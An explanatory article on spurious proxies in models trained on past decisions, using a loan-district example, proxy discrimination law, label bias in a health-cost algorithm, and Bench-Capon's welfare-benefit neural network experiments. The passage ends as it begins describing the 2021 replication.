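# Spurious proxies in models trained on past decisions, and why they persist after their causes change

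## Decision models, the rules behind decisions and the records they learn from

A decision model is a trained system that takes the facts of a case and returns a decision, or a score that someone uses to decide. Lenders use such models to screen loan applications, and schools use them to grade essays. A decision model learns the conditions it applies from records of earlier cases, through machine learning, instead of having a programmer write them. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe such a model as a function from the features of a case to a decision, generalised from the digital records left by experts and decision makers.

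Those records usually show what people decided but not why. A model can therefore match past decisions closely while following a different rule from the one people applied. It may rely on a spurious proxy, which is roughly a feature that accompanied the right decision in the records but played no part in making it right. The model appears to work as long as the feature and the right decision occur together. Once the circumstances that linked them end, the model keeps using the feature and makes errors that didn't show up in earlier tests.

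### Features, labels, weights and training

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable and a label as the "answer" part of a training case. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's income and the monthly instalment, and the label might be "refused". Real lending data look similar. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment on loans with six features each: monthly income, credit score, interest rate, loan amount, number of months to repay and monthly instalment.

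The simplest models multiply each feature by a number called its weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. In Google's example, feature values of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give a sum of −2.0. Neural networks chain many such sums together, with a non-linear step after each, so nobody can read a rule from their weights, but they are trained on the same principle.

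Training starts from largely arbitrary weights. The system computes an output for each case, uses a loss function to measure how far that output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over all the cases until the loss nearly stops falling. Training does not use the officials' reasons. If two sets of weights reproduce the labels equally well, counting errors on those cases gives no reason to prefer the set that matches the officials' reasoning.

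### Loan refusals in district Z

Suppose that a bank's loan officers refuse anyone whose monthly income is below three times the monthly instalment. A factory in district Z has closed and incomes there have dropped, so most of the people the officers refuse live in Z. Six applicants from the bank's records:

| Applicant | District | Monthly income | Monthly instalment | Income ÷ instalment | Officers' decision |
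|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | 1,200 | 500 | 2.4 | Refused |
| B | Z | 900 | 350 | 2.6 | Refused |
| C | Z | 1,600 | 700 | 2.3 | Refused |
| D | X | 2,000 | 500 | 4.0 | Granted |
| E | Y | 1,400 | 400 | 3.5 | Granted |
| F | X | 2,700 | 600 | 4.5 | Granted |

The rule "refuse if income is too low" matches all six decisions, provided "too low" means too low for the instalment (the officers refused C, who earns more than E). The rule "refuse if from Z" also matches all six.

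Both rules are weighted sums of the kind just described. The district feature is 1 for Z and 0 for anywhere else, and a score above zero means refusal. Weights of −1 on income, 3 on the instalment and 0 on the district give the officers' rule, because 3 × instalment − income is positive exactly when income is less than three times the instalment. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the district rule. Neither rule makes an error on these six people.

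The officers' rule and the district rule give different results for applicant G, who lives in Z but works in another town, earns 2,400 a month and asks for a loan with an instalment of 500. G's income is 4.8 times the instalment, so the officers would grant the loan, but the district rule leads to a refusal.

A model can also mix the two. Weights of −1, 3 and 1,000 fit the six applicants perfectly, but in effect they require everyone in Z to earn an extra 1,000 a month. G's score is 1,500 − 2,400 + 1,000 = 100, which means refusal. The model still responds to income, so someone who tested it with a few different salaries might be reassured.

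The bank will test its model before using it. Testing on the training cases would prove little. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* points out that on its own training data a linear model never does worse than one that always returns the same constant, even if the data are random noise. The usual practice is to hold some cases back, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out cases. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so 40 right out of 50 is 80%. The result estimates how well the model will do on a random future case.

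Say the bank has 1,000 past applications. The officers refused 190 of the 200 from Z and 20 of the 800 from elsewhere. The bank holds back 200 applications in the same proportions, with 40 from Z (38 refused) and 160 from elsewhere (4 refused). On these, the district rule is wrong about the two people in Z whom the officers accepted and the four people elsewhere whom they refused, so it gets 194 out of 200 right, or 97%. Granting every loan would have scored 79%, so in a sense the model has learned a good deal.

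The 97% is a correct measurement, but it covers only cases like the ones in the records. Google's definition of machine learning includes the same condition: a trained model makes useful predictions on new data "drawn from the same distribution" as the training data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treats the split into training and test data as the one simple trick the whole field depends on, but also reports critics' complaint that researchers build models that exploit accidental regularities in a dataset, so test scores give a skewed picture of what the models can do. A held-out set drawn from the bank's own files contains the same accidental regularity as the training set and includes hardly anyone like G.

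### The rule, its cause and the district

The generating rule is whatever produced the decisions in the records. Here it is the officers' practice of refusing applicants whose income is below three times the instalment. The rule does not have to be written in a manual, as long as the officers follow it.

The cause of a rule is whatever makes it apply or work. A borrower who pays out more than a third of their monthly income has little left for a broken boiler or a few weeks of illness, and so is more likely to miss payments. The bank wants to avoid defaults, and the threshold helps it do so. If a regulator had imposed the threshold, the regulation would also be part of the cause.

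The factory closure explains why refusals cluster in Z, but not why the officers look at income. They did that before the factory closed and would do it if Z had never existed, so living in Z is neither their rule nor its cause.

Each of these can change separately. If a new employer moves into the old factory, incomes in Z recover and the link between district and refusal disappears, but the officers' rule and the reason for it stay the same. If instead the government starts insuring borrowers' instalments against hardship, much of the reason for the threshold disappears. The officers may keep applying it anyway, in which case refusals will still cluster in Z.

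### Copying decisions and predicting outcomes

The labels in the table are the bank's decisions, "refused" or "granted". If the bank had used the outcomes "defaulted" and "repaid" instead, the features and training procedure would be the same, but the model would predict whether an applicant will repay the loan.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes three ways to automate decisions. Programmers can translate an existing written policy into software, which needs no machine learning. Where people have relied on informal judgement, a model can learn to reproduce their past decisions. A model can also learn to predict an outcome that stands for the institution's goal, such as repayment, and the institution acts on the prediction. Credit scoring takes this third approach. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) calls it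 a statistical technology that quantifies the credit risk of a prospective or current borrower.

A model that copies people's decisions needs to make similar decisions, but not necessarily to recover the weight people gave to each criterion. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of essay grading. A model that awards higher marks for sophisticated vocabulary may agree quite well with human graders, since better essays tend to contain such words. Vocabulary is a proxy here, like the district in the loan example, and checking for it is a poor substitute for judging whether an essay is coherent and factually accurate.

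A model that copies past decisions also copies their faults, and Guidotti and colleagues warn that it is likely to inherit any bias in the records. Even without bias, past decisions are an indirect guide to outcomes. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) tests a model trained on historical screening decisions against a downstream outcome, whether services were offered. The model's mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.3207, significantly worse than that of models trained on the downstream outcome, even though it had access to all the confounding variables. This is unsurprising, as the paper notes, because the model was trained to predict the screeners' decisions, and it would presumably have beaten the others if tested against those decisions.

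Outcome labels have their own defects. A bank finds out whether a loan goes bad only if it makes the loan, so its labels are selective. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) observes that the available training data then depend on earlier decisions. Some apparent outcomes also indirectly reflect human decisions. A police force without a full record of crimes may train a model on arrests, which depend on where officers went and whom they chose to detain.

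The label determines what counts as a mistake. Refusing G is a mistake for a model trained to copy the officers' decisions, because they would have approved G, while for a model trained to predict default it is a mistake if G would have repaid. The district rule can cause mistakes under either label.

### Observing a feature and changing it

In the bank's records, the officers turned down 95% of applicants from Z and 2.5% of everyone else. This association is useful for predicting the officers' next decisions. Causation concerns whether a decision would change if something about the applicant changed. The officers would decide exactly as before if an applicant moved across the district boundary with the same income and instalment, but they might well decide differently if the applicant's income doubled.

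*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this. P(y | X = x) is the probability of y among cases where X is observed to equal x, while P(y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. In the paper's medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, so the treatment can be associated with poor recovery even if it helps. Severity is a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and recovery and so creates a link between them.

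A separate question is what would change a model's output. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who asks to borrow 10,000. Their rule for the refusal is that the applicant is aged 25 or under, is jobless and wants more than 5,000. With a clerk's job and a car, the same applicant would get the loan. This describes how the model's output responds to its inputs, but it doesn't show whether owning a car makes anyone more likely to repay.

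### Distribution shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is now used on. Suppose the new employer arrives in Z, and only 20 of the next 200 applicants from the district fall below the threshold. The district rule now refuses 180 people whom the officers would accept. If it still wrongly accepts 20 of the 800 applicants from elsewhere, its accuracy drops from 97% to 80%. A model that had learned the officers' rule would still make no errors.

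Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for given facts. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold from three times the instalment to twice. Applicants A, B and C, with ratios between 2.3 and 2.6, now qualify, though their incomes and instalments haven't changed. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would be wrong about all three.

Definitions of concept drift vary. Barboza and colleagues note that most count any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, which includes both of the bank's changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of features, P(X), while the distribution of answers for given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(Y), while the features typical of each answer stay the same. Concept drift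 is a change in P(Y | X). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) is among the papers that call a change in P(Y | X) "real" drift and the other changes "virtual". For decision models, the narrow sense of concept drift is the useful one, because it identifies when even a model with the right rule needs a new rule.

A drop in accuracy does not show which of these has happened. A model that gets 98% of grants and 80% of refusals right has an overall accuracy of 96.2% when refusals make up 10% of cases and 90.8% when they make up 40%, even if its weights and the lending rule stay the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* warns that drift detectors that monitor the error rate can raise an alarm when only the mix of cases has changed.

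Large shifts in the features can also occur with no sign of concept drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports on fraud data in which between 54% and 70% of the 376 features changed their distribution in each of four later periods. Performance did not drop significantly. A classifier trained to tell the later cases from the earlier ones also did no better when the fraud labels were added, although the labels should have helped if the relation between features and fraud had changed. Both tests can miss a small change, but a large one is unlikely given both results.

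Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on which features are considered. When incomes in Z recover, the probability of refusal given income and instalment does not change, but the probability given the district alone falls from 95% to 10%. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that if the process that produces one variable changes, the distribution of the outcome given all its direct causes stays fixed, while its association with variables further upstream may shift. For a model that uses only the district, the recovery therefore looks the same as a change in the bank's policy, even though the officers still apply the same threshold.

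## When a feature is a proxy and when a proxy is spurious

In the loan example, the district stands in for something the bank may lawfully consider, a low income relative to the instalment. Most writing on proxies concerns features that stand in for something a decision maker must not consider, such as race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose model, trained on twenty years of loans with no data on skin colour, predicts default from postcodes. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst trace the problem to "redundant encodings", meaning that other data contain the information the bank left out.

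Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed what people mean when they call such a feature a proxy and found several relationships. For example, "Postcode is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association between two facts about people, while "The scoring model uses postcode as a proxy for race" describes a model and can be false even where postcode and race are closely associated. Tschantz found no combination of relationships that is clearly necessary and sufficient for a feature to be a proxy. The word is more apt when more of the relationships hold and when they hold more strongly.

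### Postcode and race, element by element

The central element is capacity, which is how accurately the proxy (postcode) can recreate its target (race). Capacity depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. In the example, a company markets a hiring tool worldwide, but all its customers are in the United States, particularly in Georgia, and most of all in Atlanta. The statistics don't determine which of the four correlations should be used to decide whether the feature is a proxy. A lender has the same difficulty if postcodes separate racial groups sharply in one city and hardly at all in another.

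A feature's capacity to act as a proxy also depends on the model's other inputs. The language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when the country is also known. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that US lenders similarly combine surname and address to estimate applicants' race when they check their own models for bias, because they rarely have data on it.

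A feature can be weakly correlated with group membership overall and still have one value that reveals it. Suppose a yes/no feature is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The feature says little about most members, but a "yes" identifies someone as a member, and a flexible model can single out exactly those people. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, therefore measures a feature by its most revealing value. The evidence a value provides is B, its frequency inside the group divided by its frequency outside. If the group's share of the population is π, its share among people with that value is Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ). If the limit on B is 19, a postcode reaches it when 95% of its residents belong to a group that makes up half the population, or when 37% belong to a group that makes up 3% of it. A flat limit of 95% on the group's share would require a B of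 about 614 for the smaller group, and so would miss most of its proxies.

Defining a proxy by capacity alone is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race when a model uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

A model uses postcode as a proxy only if postcode affects the score. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model is unlikely to use a potential proxy that does not help it predict. One way to check for use is to change an applicant's postcode, keep every other input fixed and see whether the score moves. Datta and colleagues define influence this way. Another is to let the inputs that depend on postcode change with it. The two checks can give different results. Suppose a model adds ten points for an expensive postcode and subtracts ten for the higher rent people pay there. Changing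 only the postcode to an expensive one raises the score by ten points, but changing the rent as well leaves the score where it was.

The target, race, is unused if the model does not take it as an input. Many discussions assume the target is unused, but Tschantz doesn't require this, since a model could use race directly and also use postcode because postcode correlates with race.

Tschantz calls the effect on final decisions "bottom line impact", meaning an association between race and the scores. A model can use postcode without producing this association if other features offset postcode's effect. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy is to bring cases over neutral-looking hiring practices only when the overall results also differ between groups. A gap in the results doesn't show that postcode caused it, since income might have. Tschantz treats the causal link between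 the feature and the gap as a further element.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as cases where a model relies on a feature such as postcode because it tracks a protected trait such as race. The statistical sign is that postcode stops helping to predict default once race is known. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives a hypothetical example with marital status in place of race. A bank finds that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts each explain half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the contribution of both features drops to zero.

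Postcode, the best-known proxy in lending, would probably not count as one in practice under a definition that requires a proxy to predict *only* through its link to the trait it stands in for. Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that postcodes also track wealth and income, which predict repayment among people of the same race.

Substitution means the model uses postcode because it cannot use race. An auditor can train one model with race and one without, then compare the weight each puts on postcode. A lower weight in the model with race suggests postcode was substituting for race in the other model. The comparison can mislead, because some training methods share weight among features that carry the same information. Ridge regression (a method that penalises large weights) puts 0.5 on each of two identical features but 1 on either feature alone, so each looks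 like a substitute for the other.

A feature that substitutes for a banned one is usually used because of its capacity to predict the banned one, but not always. Suppose a lender isn't allowed to use race, so it substitutes expensive bank-statement data that predict repayment but are unrelated to race.

The district in the loan example has the capacity to act as a proxy, and the district rule uses that capacity. But the bank never withheld income or instalment from the model. Removing a forbidden feature can lead a model to rely on a proxy, but a model can also do so when the real criterion is among its inputs.

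### Three tests for "spurious"

None of Tschantz's elements makes a proxy spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or if some outside variable accounts for it. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found that 12 (4%) relied on causation to judge whether a correlation was spurious. Other reasons were that the correlation did not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or was one a human would not have used (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what developers intended and expected, and is rarely a property of the data alone.

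For a decision model, the intended rule is often known, or at least there is one to look for, so we can ask whether a feature is absent from the rule that generated the decisions. The district is absent from that rule because the officers never considered it.

Under a causal test, a feature counts as a cause if changing it would change the decision or outcome. The district is harder to classify by this test. Someone who moves to Z and has to take a local job may earn less, and the officers may then refuse them. Living in Z can therefore cause refusal by lowering income, even though nobody at the bank looks at addresses.

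A third way to define a spurious feature is by its instability. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature spurious if its distribution among cases with a given label differs between the training data and the test data. For core features, that distribution stays the same. In the bank's records, 90% of refusals came from district Z. After incomes recover, only half do, so the district counts as spurious by this definition.

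Read strictly, this definition can also classify the officers' own criterion as spurious. If a recession lowered the typical income of refused applicants from 2.5 to 1.5 times the instalment, the distribution of that ratio among refusals would also change, even though the threshold stayed at three. The definition also needs a list of the changes that matter. Bell and Wang observe that no correlation survives every possible change, so requiring complete stability would make every correlation spurious.

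Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) study detectors of synthetic speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They define a shortcut as a model's reliance on an accidental link in its training data, and they treat a later drop in accuracy as a symptom. In a widely used 2019 dataset, silences helped to tell real recordings from fake ones because of how particular systems had generated the fakes. The organisers of a later edition trimmed the silences from its evaluation data, which nearly removed this difference between real and fake recordings. Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, such as compression on a phone line, which makes speech harder for almost any detector to judge.

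The generating rule is the best starting point for defining a spurious proxy in models that copy decisions. A proxy is spurious if its link to the correct decision holds in the training data but is not part of the generating rule and can break. The link can break in a single case as well as through a large change. For example, applicant G, the well-paid commuter from Z, is wrongly refused while the factory is still closed and the overall correlation is as strong as ever.

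### Cases on which the tests disagree

| Feature and what the model predicts | Part of the generating rule? | Would changing it change the answer? | Stable link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| District Z, officers' refusals | No | Only by changing income | No |
| Moonlight, height of the tide | No | No | Yes |
| Age, pension granted at 67 | Yes | Yes | Until the law changes |
| Divorce, default on a loan | No lending rule may include it | Yes, if divorce causes default | Probably |
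| Mention of a minority group, abusive post | No | No | Yes |
| District Z, where officers refuse by district | Yes | Yes | While the practice lasts |

In Bell and Wang's moonlight example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from peak brightness. The link is spurious in the statistical sense, but it rests on a regularity that will last longer than any model. It can still fail locally, for example if a floodlight beside the light meter raises the reading without changing the tide.

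Pension age is a proxy that lawmakers chose. Suppose a statute grants a pension at 67 because many people of that age can no longer work. Age is an imperfect guide to who can work, but it is the condition in the statute, so a model that grants pensions at 67 has learned the rule. It will refuse a 60-year-old with a disabling back injury and accept a healthy 70-year-old, and both decisions are correct under the statute. If older people became healthier, the reason for the age limit would weaken, but the model's answers would still be correct. By contrast, if a disability benefit depends on a medical examination and most successful claimants are over 60, a model that relies on age is using a spurious proxy.

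Divorce might cause default, for instance because one income has to cover a loan that two people took out. If it does, a model trained to predict default is using a real cause when it uses divorce, and the objection is that US law bars lenders from refusing credit because of marital status. Officers who obeyed that law did not base their decisions on divorce. A model trained to predict those decisions is using a spurious proxy if it refuses divorced applicants because they tended to have lower incomes, even if divorce also makes default more likely.

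A stable proxy can still cause errors. Bell and Wang note that much online abuse targets minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and abusive language is real and lasting. A moderation model that relies on this correlation will penalise innocent mentions, and will do so for as long as the correlation lasts. Some systems have rated neutral words such as "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic, although these words are not part of a moderator's rule against abuse.

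Finally, the deciders may have used the proxy themselves. If the loan officers had refused everyone from Z without looking at incomes, the district would be the generating rule. A model that refused G would correctly reproduce the bank's practice, and comparing it with more of the officers' decisions would reveal no fault. The district would still be a poor guide to repayment, but the bank would have no recent repayment records from Z to show this.

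### Health costs as a proxy for health

In the cases above, only the input is wrong. The label can also be a proxy, in which case a model can predict the wrong thing even when it uses sensible inputs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers wanted to find people with complex health needs but trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which insurers record routinely. They left race out of the inputs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

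The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. To estimate the effect on enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

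The algorithm looked fair when tested on costs, the label it was trained to predict. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same bias with respect to health. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to differences in how doctors and patients deal with each other.

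They then trained three new models that differed only in their label. Among the highest-risk patients, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. This loss is modest for a programme meant to help sick people but larger for one meant to cut spending. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each risk band.

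Illness causes spending, and the two are highly correlated, so cost is not a spurious proxy for health in the way the district is for affordability. But the relation between illness and spending differs by race. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) call a label that results from the true quantity unbiased if, once that quantity is known, the label no longer depends on group membership. Costs fail this condition because spending differs between equally ill Black and White patients. Mhasawade and colleagues also show that a common repair, fitting a separate model for each group, may make cost predictions more accurate for both groups and thereby introduce unfairness in health. Detecting the problem requires a second measure closer to the real aim, as the count of chronic conditions was here.

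### When using a proxy is objectionable

A proxy can be objectionable without being spurious, as when officers deliberately refuse applicants based on their district. Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that the dispute over what counts as a proxy is largely about how the law should treat it.

Hellman sorts existing accounts of proxies by the connection they require between a feature and the trait it stands in for. Prince and Schwarcz require a statistical connection. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson requires a history of discrimination that explains why the feature picks out the people it does, but not a present correlation. The US Supreme Court requires intent. In its 1979 *Feeney* decision, it considered a hiring preference for veterans, 97.7% of whom were men at the time, and asked whether the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women.

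Each account misses a plausible proxy. Suppose a life insurer is barred from using genetic information, and its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Prince and Schwarcz's account covers this case. The other two may miss it, because there may be no history of discrimination behind the group and no intent behind the model. Now suppose a bank's model excludes many Black and Latino borrowers through their postcodes, without anyone intending it. Only Johnson's account covers this case.

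Hellman thinks people use the word in all three ways, and that looking at usage can't settle which is right. Calling a feature a proxy, in the sense that matters, means holding that a decision based on it should require the same justification as a decision based on race or sex. Whether it should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits. If discrimination means acting for a reason one has adopted, a model will rarely discriminate by proxy unless someone instructs it to, since it has no reasons of its own. Hellman holds instead that discrimination only requires the trait to cause the different treatment. Hellman also thinks the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is therefore an objectionable proxy if it is causally connected to the protected trait and using it expresses something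 similar to using the trait itself.

On this account, a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because excluding them conveys much the same message as excluding women. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the policy to admit more Black and Latino students. Postcodes in lending are a less clear case, but Hellman counts them as a plausible proxy for race because people associate such exclusions with a history of racial discrimination. A minimum driving age of 16 treats people differently by age itself rather than by a proxy, and is clearly permissible.

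Fagan would decide by measuring proxy power, the ability of a model's features to stand in for protected traits. If two models predict repayment equally well, a lender should use the one with less total proxy power. Where removing a proxy reduces accuracy somewhat, lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power over time. In the example of surnames and joint accounts, the bank should switch to applicants' military history if that predicts default just as well and is unrelated to marital status. Fagan concedes that such a replacement is unlikely, because anything that predicts default equally well would probably correlate with marital status too.

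The two approaches disagree about proxies that improve accuracy. Hellman's test requires the same justification for marking down Wellesley graduates as for marking down women, however well the proxy predicts. Fagan's may allow the proxy if no comparably accurate model works without it. Hellman's test is also difficult to apply to a combination of three hundred innocuous features, which has no recognisable social meaning. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whose argument Tschantz reports, hesitate to condemn proxies nobody has noticed, partly because these are too hidden to reinforce negative attitudes. Fagan's test can be applied to such a combination, but it takes the lender's goal as given and measures accuracy against whatever label represents that goal. Applied to the health algorithm with cost as the label, it would favour the model that found the most expensive patients over the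 one that found the sickest.

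## Experiments in which an accurate model had not learned the known rule

Researchers can show that a model missed the rule behind a set of decisions only if they know the rule. They can't be sure of it with real records, because officers may follow habits that aren't in any manual. Some researchers in AI and law have therefore written a rule themselves, generated thousands of decisions from it and trained neural networks on those decisions. The networks got about 99% of new cases right, but further tests showed that they had not learned parts of the rule.

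### A hospital-visit benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that covers pensioners' expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Lawyers call a concept open-textured if nobody can fully spell out its limits in advance. Supporters of neural networks hoped that a network could learn such concepts from decided cases, without an expert's analysis. The invented benefit has precise conditions, so Bench-Capon could compare what the networks learned with the truth. A claimant has to meet all six:

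1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

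Bench-Capon chose these conditions to cover the types found in real benefits. Marriage and absence are yes/no facts, and capital has a single threshold. Age and distance are harder because each depends on another feature. Sex affects the age condition only for people between 60 and 65, and a long journey counts for or against the claimant depending on the type of patient.

Twelve features describe a claimant's situation. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features that had no effect on the outcome, to test whether irrelevant information would impair the networks. The training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Of the 1,200 ineligible cases, the program made 200 fail each condition and filled in their other features at random, so most of these claimants also failed other conditions by chance.

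Three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of weighted sums between input and output), were trained on these cases. On 2,000 new cases generated in the same way, their accuracy was 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. Bench-Capon remarked that this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

Bench-Capon then constructed claimants who met the other five conditions, and varied their age from 0 to 100. A network that had learned the rule would output 0 up to the pension age and 1 after it. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 even at very low ages, so they would have awarded this pensioners' benefit to children, and sex made no difference. The network with three layers, the least accurate of the three, did respond to age and sex, but it accepted people who were much too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were fifteen years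 apart instead of five. When Bench-Capon varied the distance to the hospital in the same way, all three networks approved nearly everyone.

### Why ignoring two conditions costs so little accuracy

Suppose a network checks only whether the claimant is married to the patient. It rejects the 200 cases designed to fail that condition. It also rejects half of the other 1,000 ineligible cases, because half of those claimants happen not to be married to the patient. In total, it rejects 700 of the 1,200 ineligible cases. By the same reasoning, Bench-Capon calculated that a network that checks two conditions rejects 1,000 cases, one that checks three rejects 1,125 and one that checks four rejects 1,175. Since all these networks also accept every eligible claimant, a network that checks four conditions makes only 25 errors in 2,400 cases.

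Bench-Capon's paper counts cases and gives no general formula, but one follows from the assumption that every condition not singled out fails half the time. If a network knows *k* of the six conditions, a share *k*/6 of the ineligible cases fail one of them by design. The remaining 1 − *k*/6 get through only if they happen to satisfy all *k* known conditions, which has a probability of 1/2^*k*. The network therefore catches

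1 − (1 − *k*/6) / 2^*k*

of the ineligible cases. For *k* = 4 this is 97.92%, and overall accuracy is 98.96%, because the other half of the cases are eligible and the network gets them all right.

Accidental failures make the score this high, so Bench-Capon also tested the networks on ineligible cases that failed exactly one condition. A network identifies only *k*/6 of these cases, so its accuracy is 1/2 + *k*/12. (This formula isn't in the 1993 paper either.) The three networks' accuracy fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%.

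| Conditions known | Accuracy when ineligible cases may fail several conditions | Accuracy when they fail exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

An accuracy of 99% on the ordinary test corresponds to four conditions, but 72% to 77% on the single-failure test corresponds to about three.

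The assumption that conditions fail half the time probably explains much of the gap. Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) and found an average of 4.1 failed conditions per ineligible case, whereas the assumption implies 3.5. With the feature ranges they used, a random claimant fails the capital condition about 70% of the time and the contributions condition 81% of the time, since only 6 of the 32 possible five-year records contain at least four payments. At these rates, a network that had learned only the conditions on contributions, marriage and absence would score 98.8% on the ordinary test and 75% on the single-failure test. Both figures are close to what Bench-Capon observed, so the networks may have learned even less of the rule than the 1993 calculation suggested.

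Unlike a model that refuses loans by district, these networks relied on conditions that are part of the generating rule, such as those on contributions, marriage and absence. A claimant who is too young happens to fail some other condition nearly every time, so the other conditions together serve as a proxy for age. The proxy gives the wrong answer when a claimant who is too young meets all of them.

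### Training on cases that fail one condition

Bench-Capon next trained networks on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 cases that each failed a single condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on the single-failure test, a rise of more than 20 percentage points.

They also improved on age, now accepting women from about 45 and men from about 50. Both ages are fifteen years too early, but the five-year gap between them is correct. On distance, they were almost exact for in-patients and accepted out-patients from about 40 miles.

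In a commentary for *A History of AI and Law in 50 Papers* (2012), Verheij notes that Bench-Capon does not explain the ages of 45 and 50. One possible reason is that the data include few claimants just below the age thresholds. If ages run from 0 to 100, there are about 30 eligible claimants for each year of age just above the thresholds, but only about three of the 200 who fail on age for each year below them. A network that can only approximate a sharp cutoff makes fewer errors if it sets the cutoff too low.

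On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% both before and after this change in training. The score was the same for a network that ignored age altogether and for one that had roughly learned it. Bench-Capon concluded that success is no guide to whether the rationale is correct. (The rationale is the knowledge that would justify a decision, such as the rule behind it.)

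Inspecting the networks was little help to someone who didn't already know the rule. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, from outcomes to features, to see which features the outcome depended on. Marriage, absence and capital stood out, but two noise features ranked above sex, and the distance and the type of patient barely showed up. Bench-Capon could find the effect of sex only by knowing that it should interact with age and testing for that.

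### The 2021 replication

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with current software, partly to check whether the 1993 result was due to outdated methods or too little data. They used the same number of layers, the same number of nodes and the same 52 noise features, and ran the whole process 50 times, from generating the data to training and testing.

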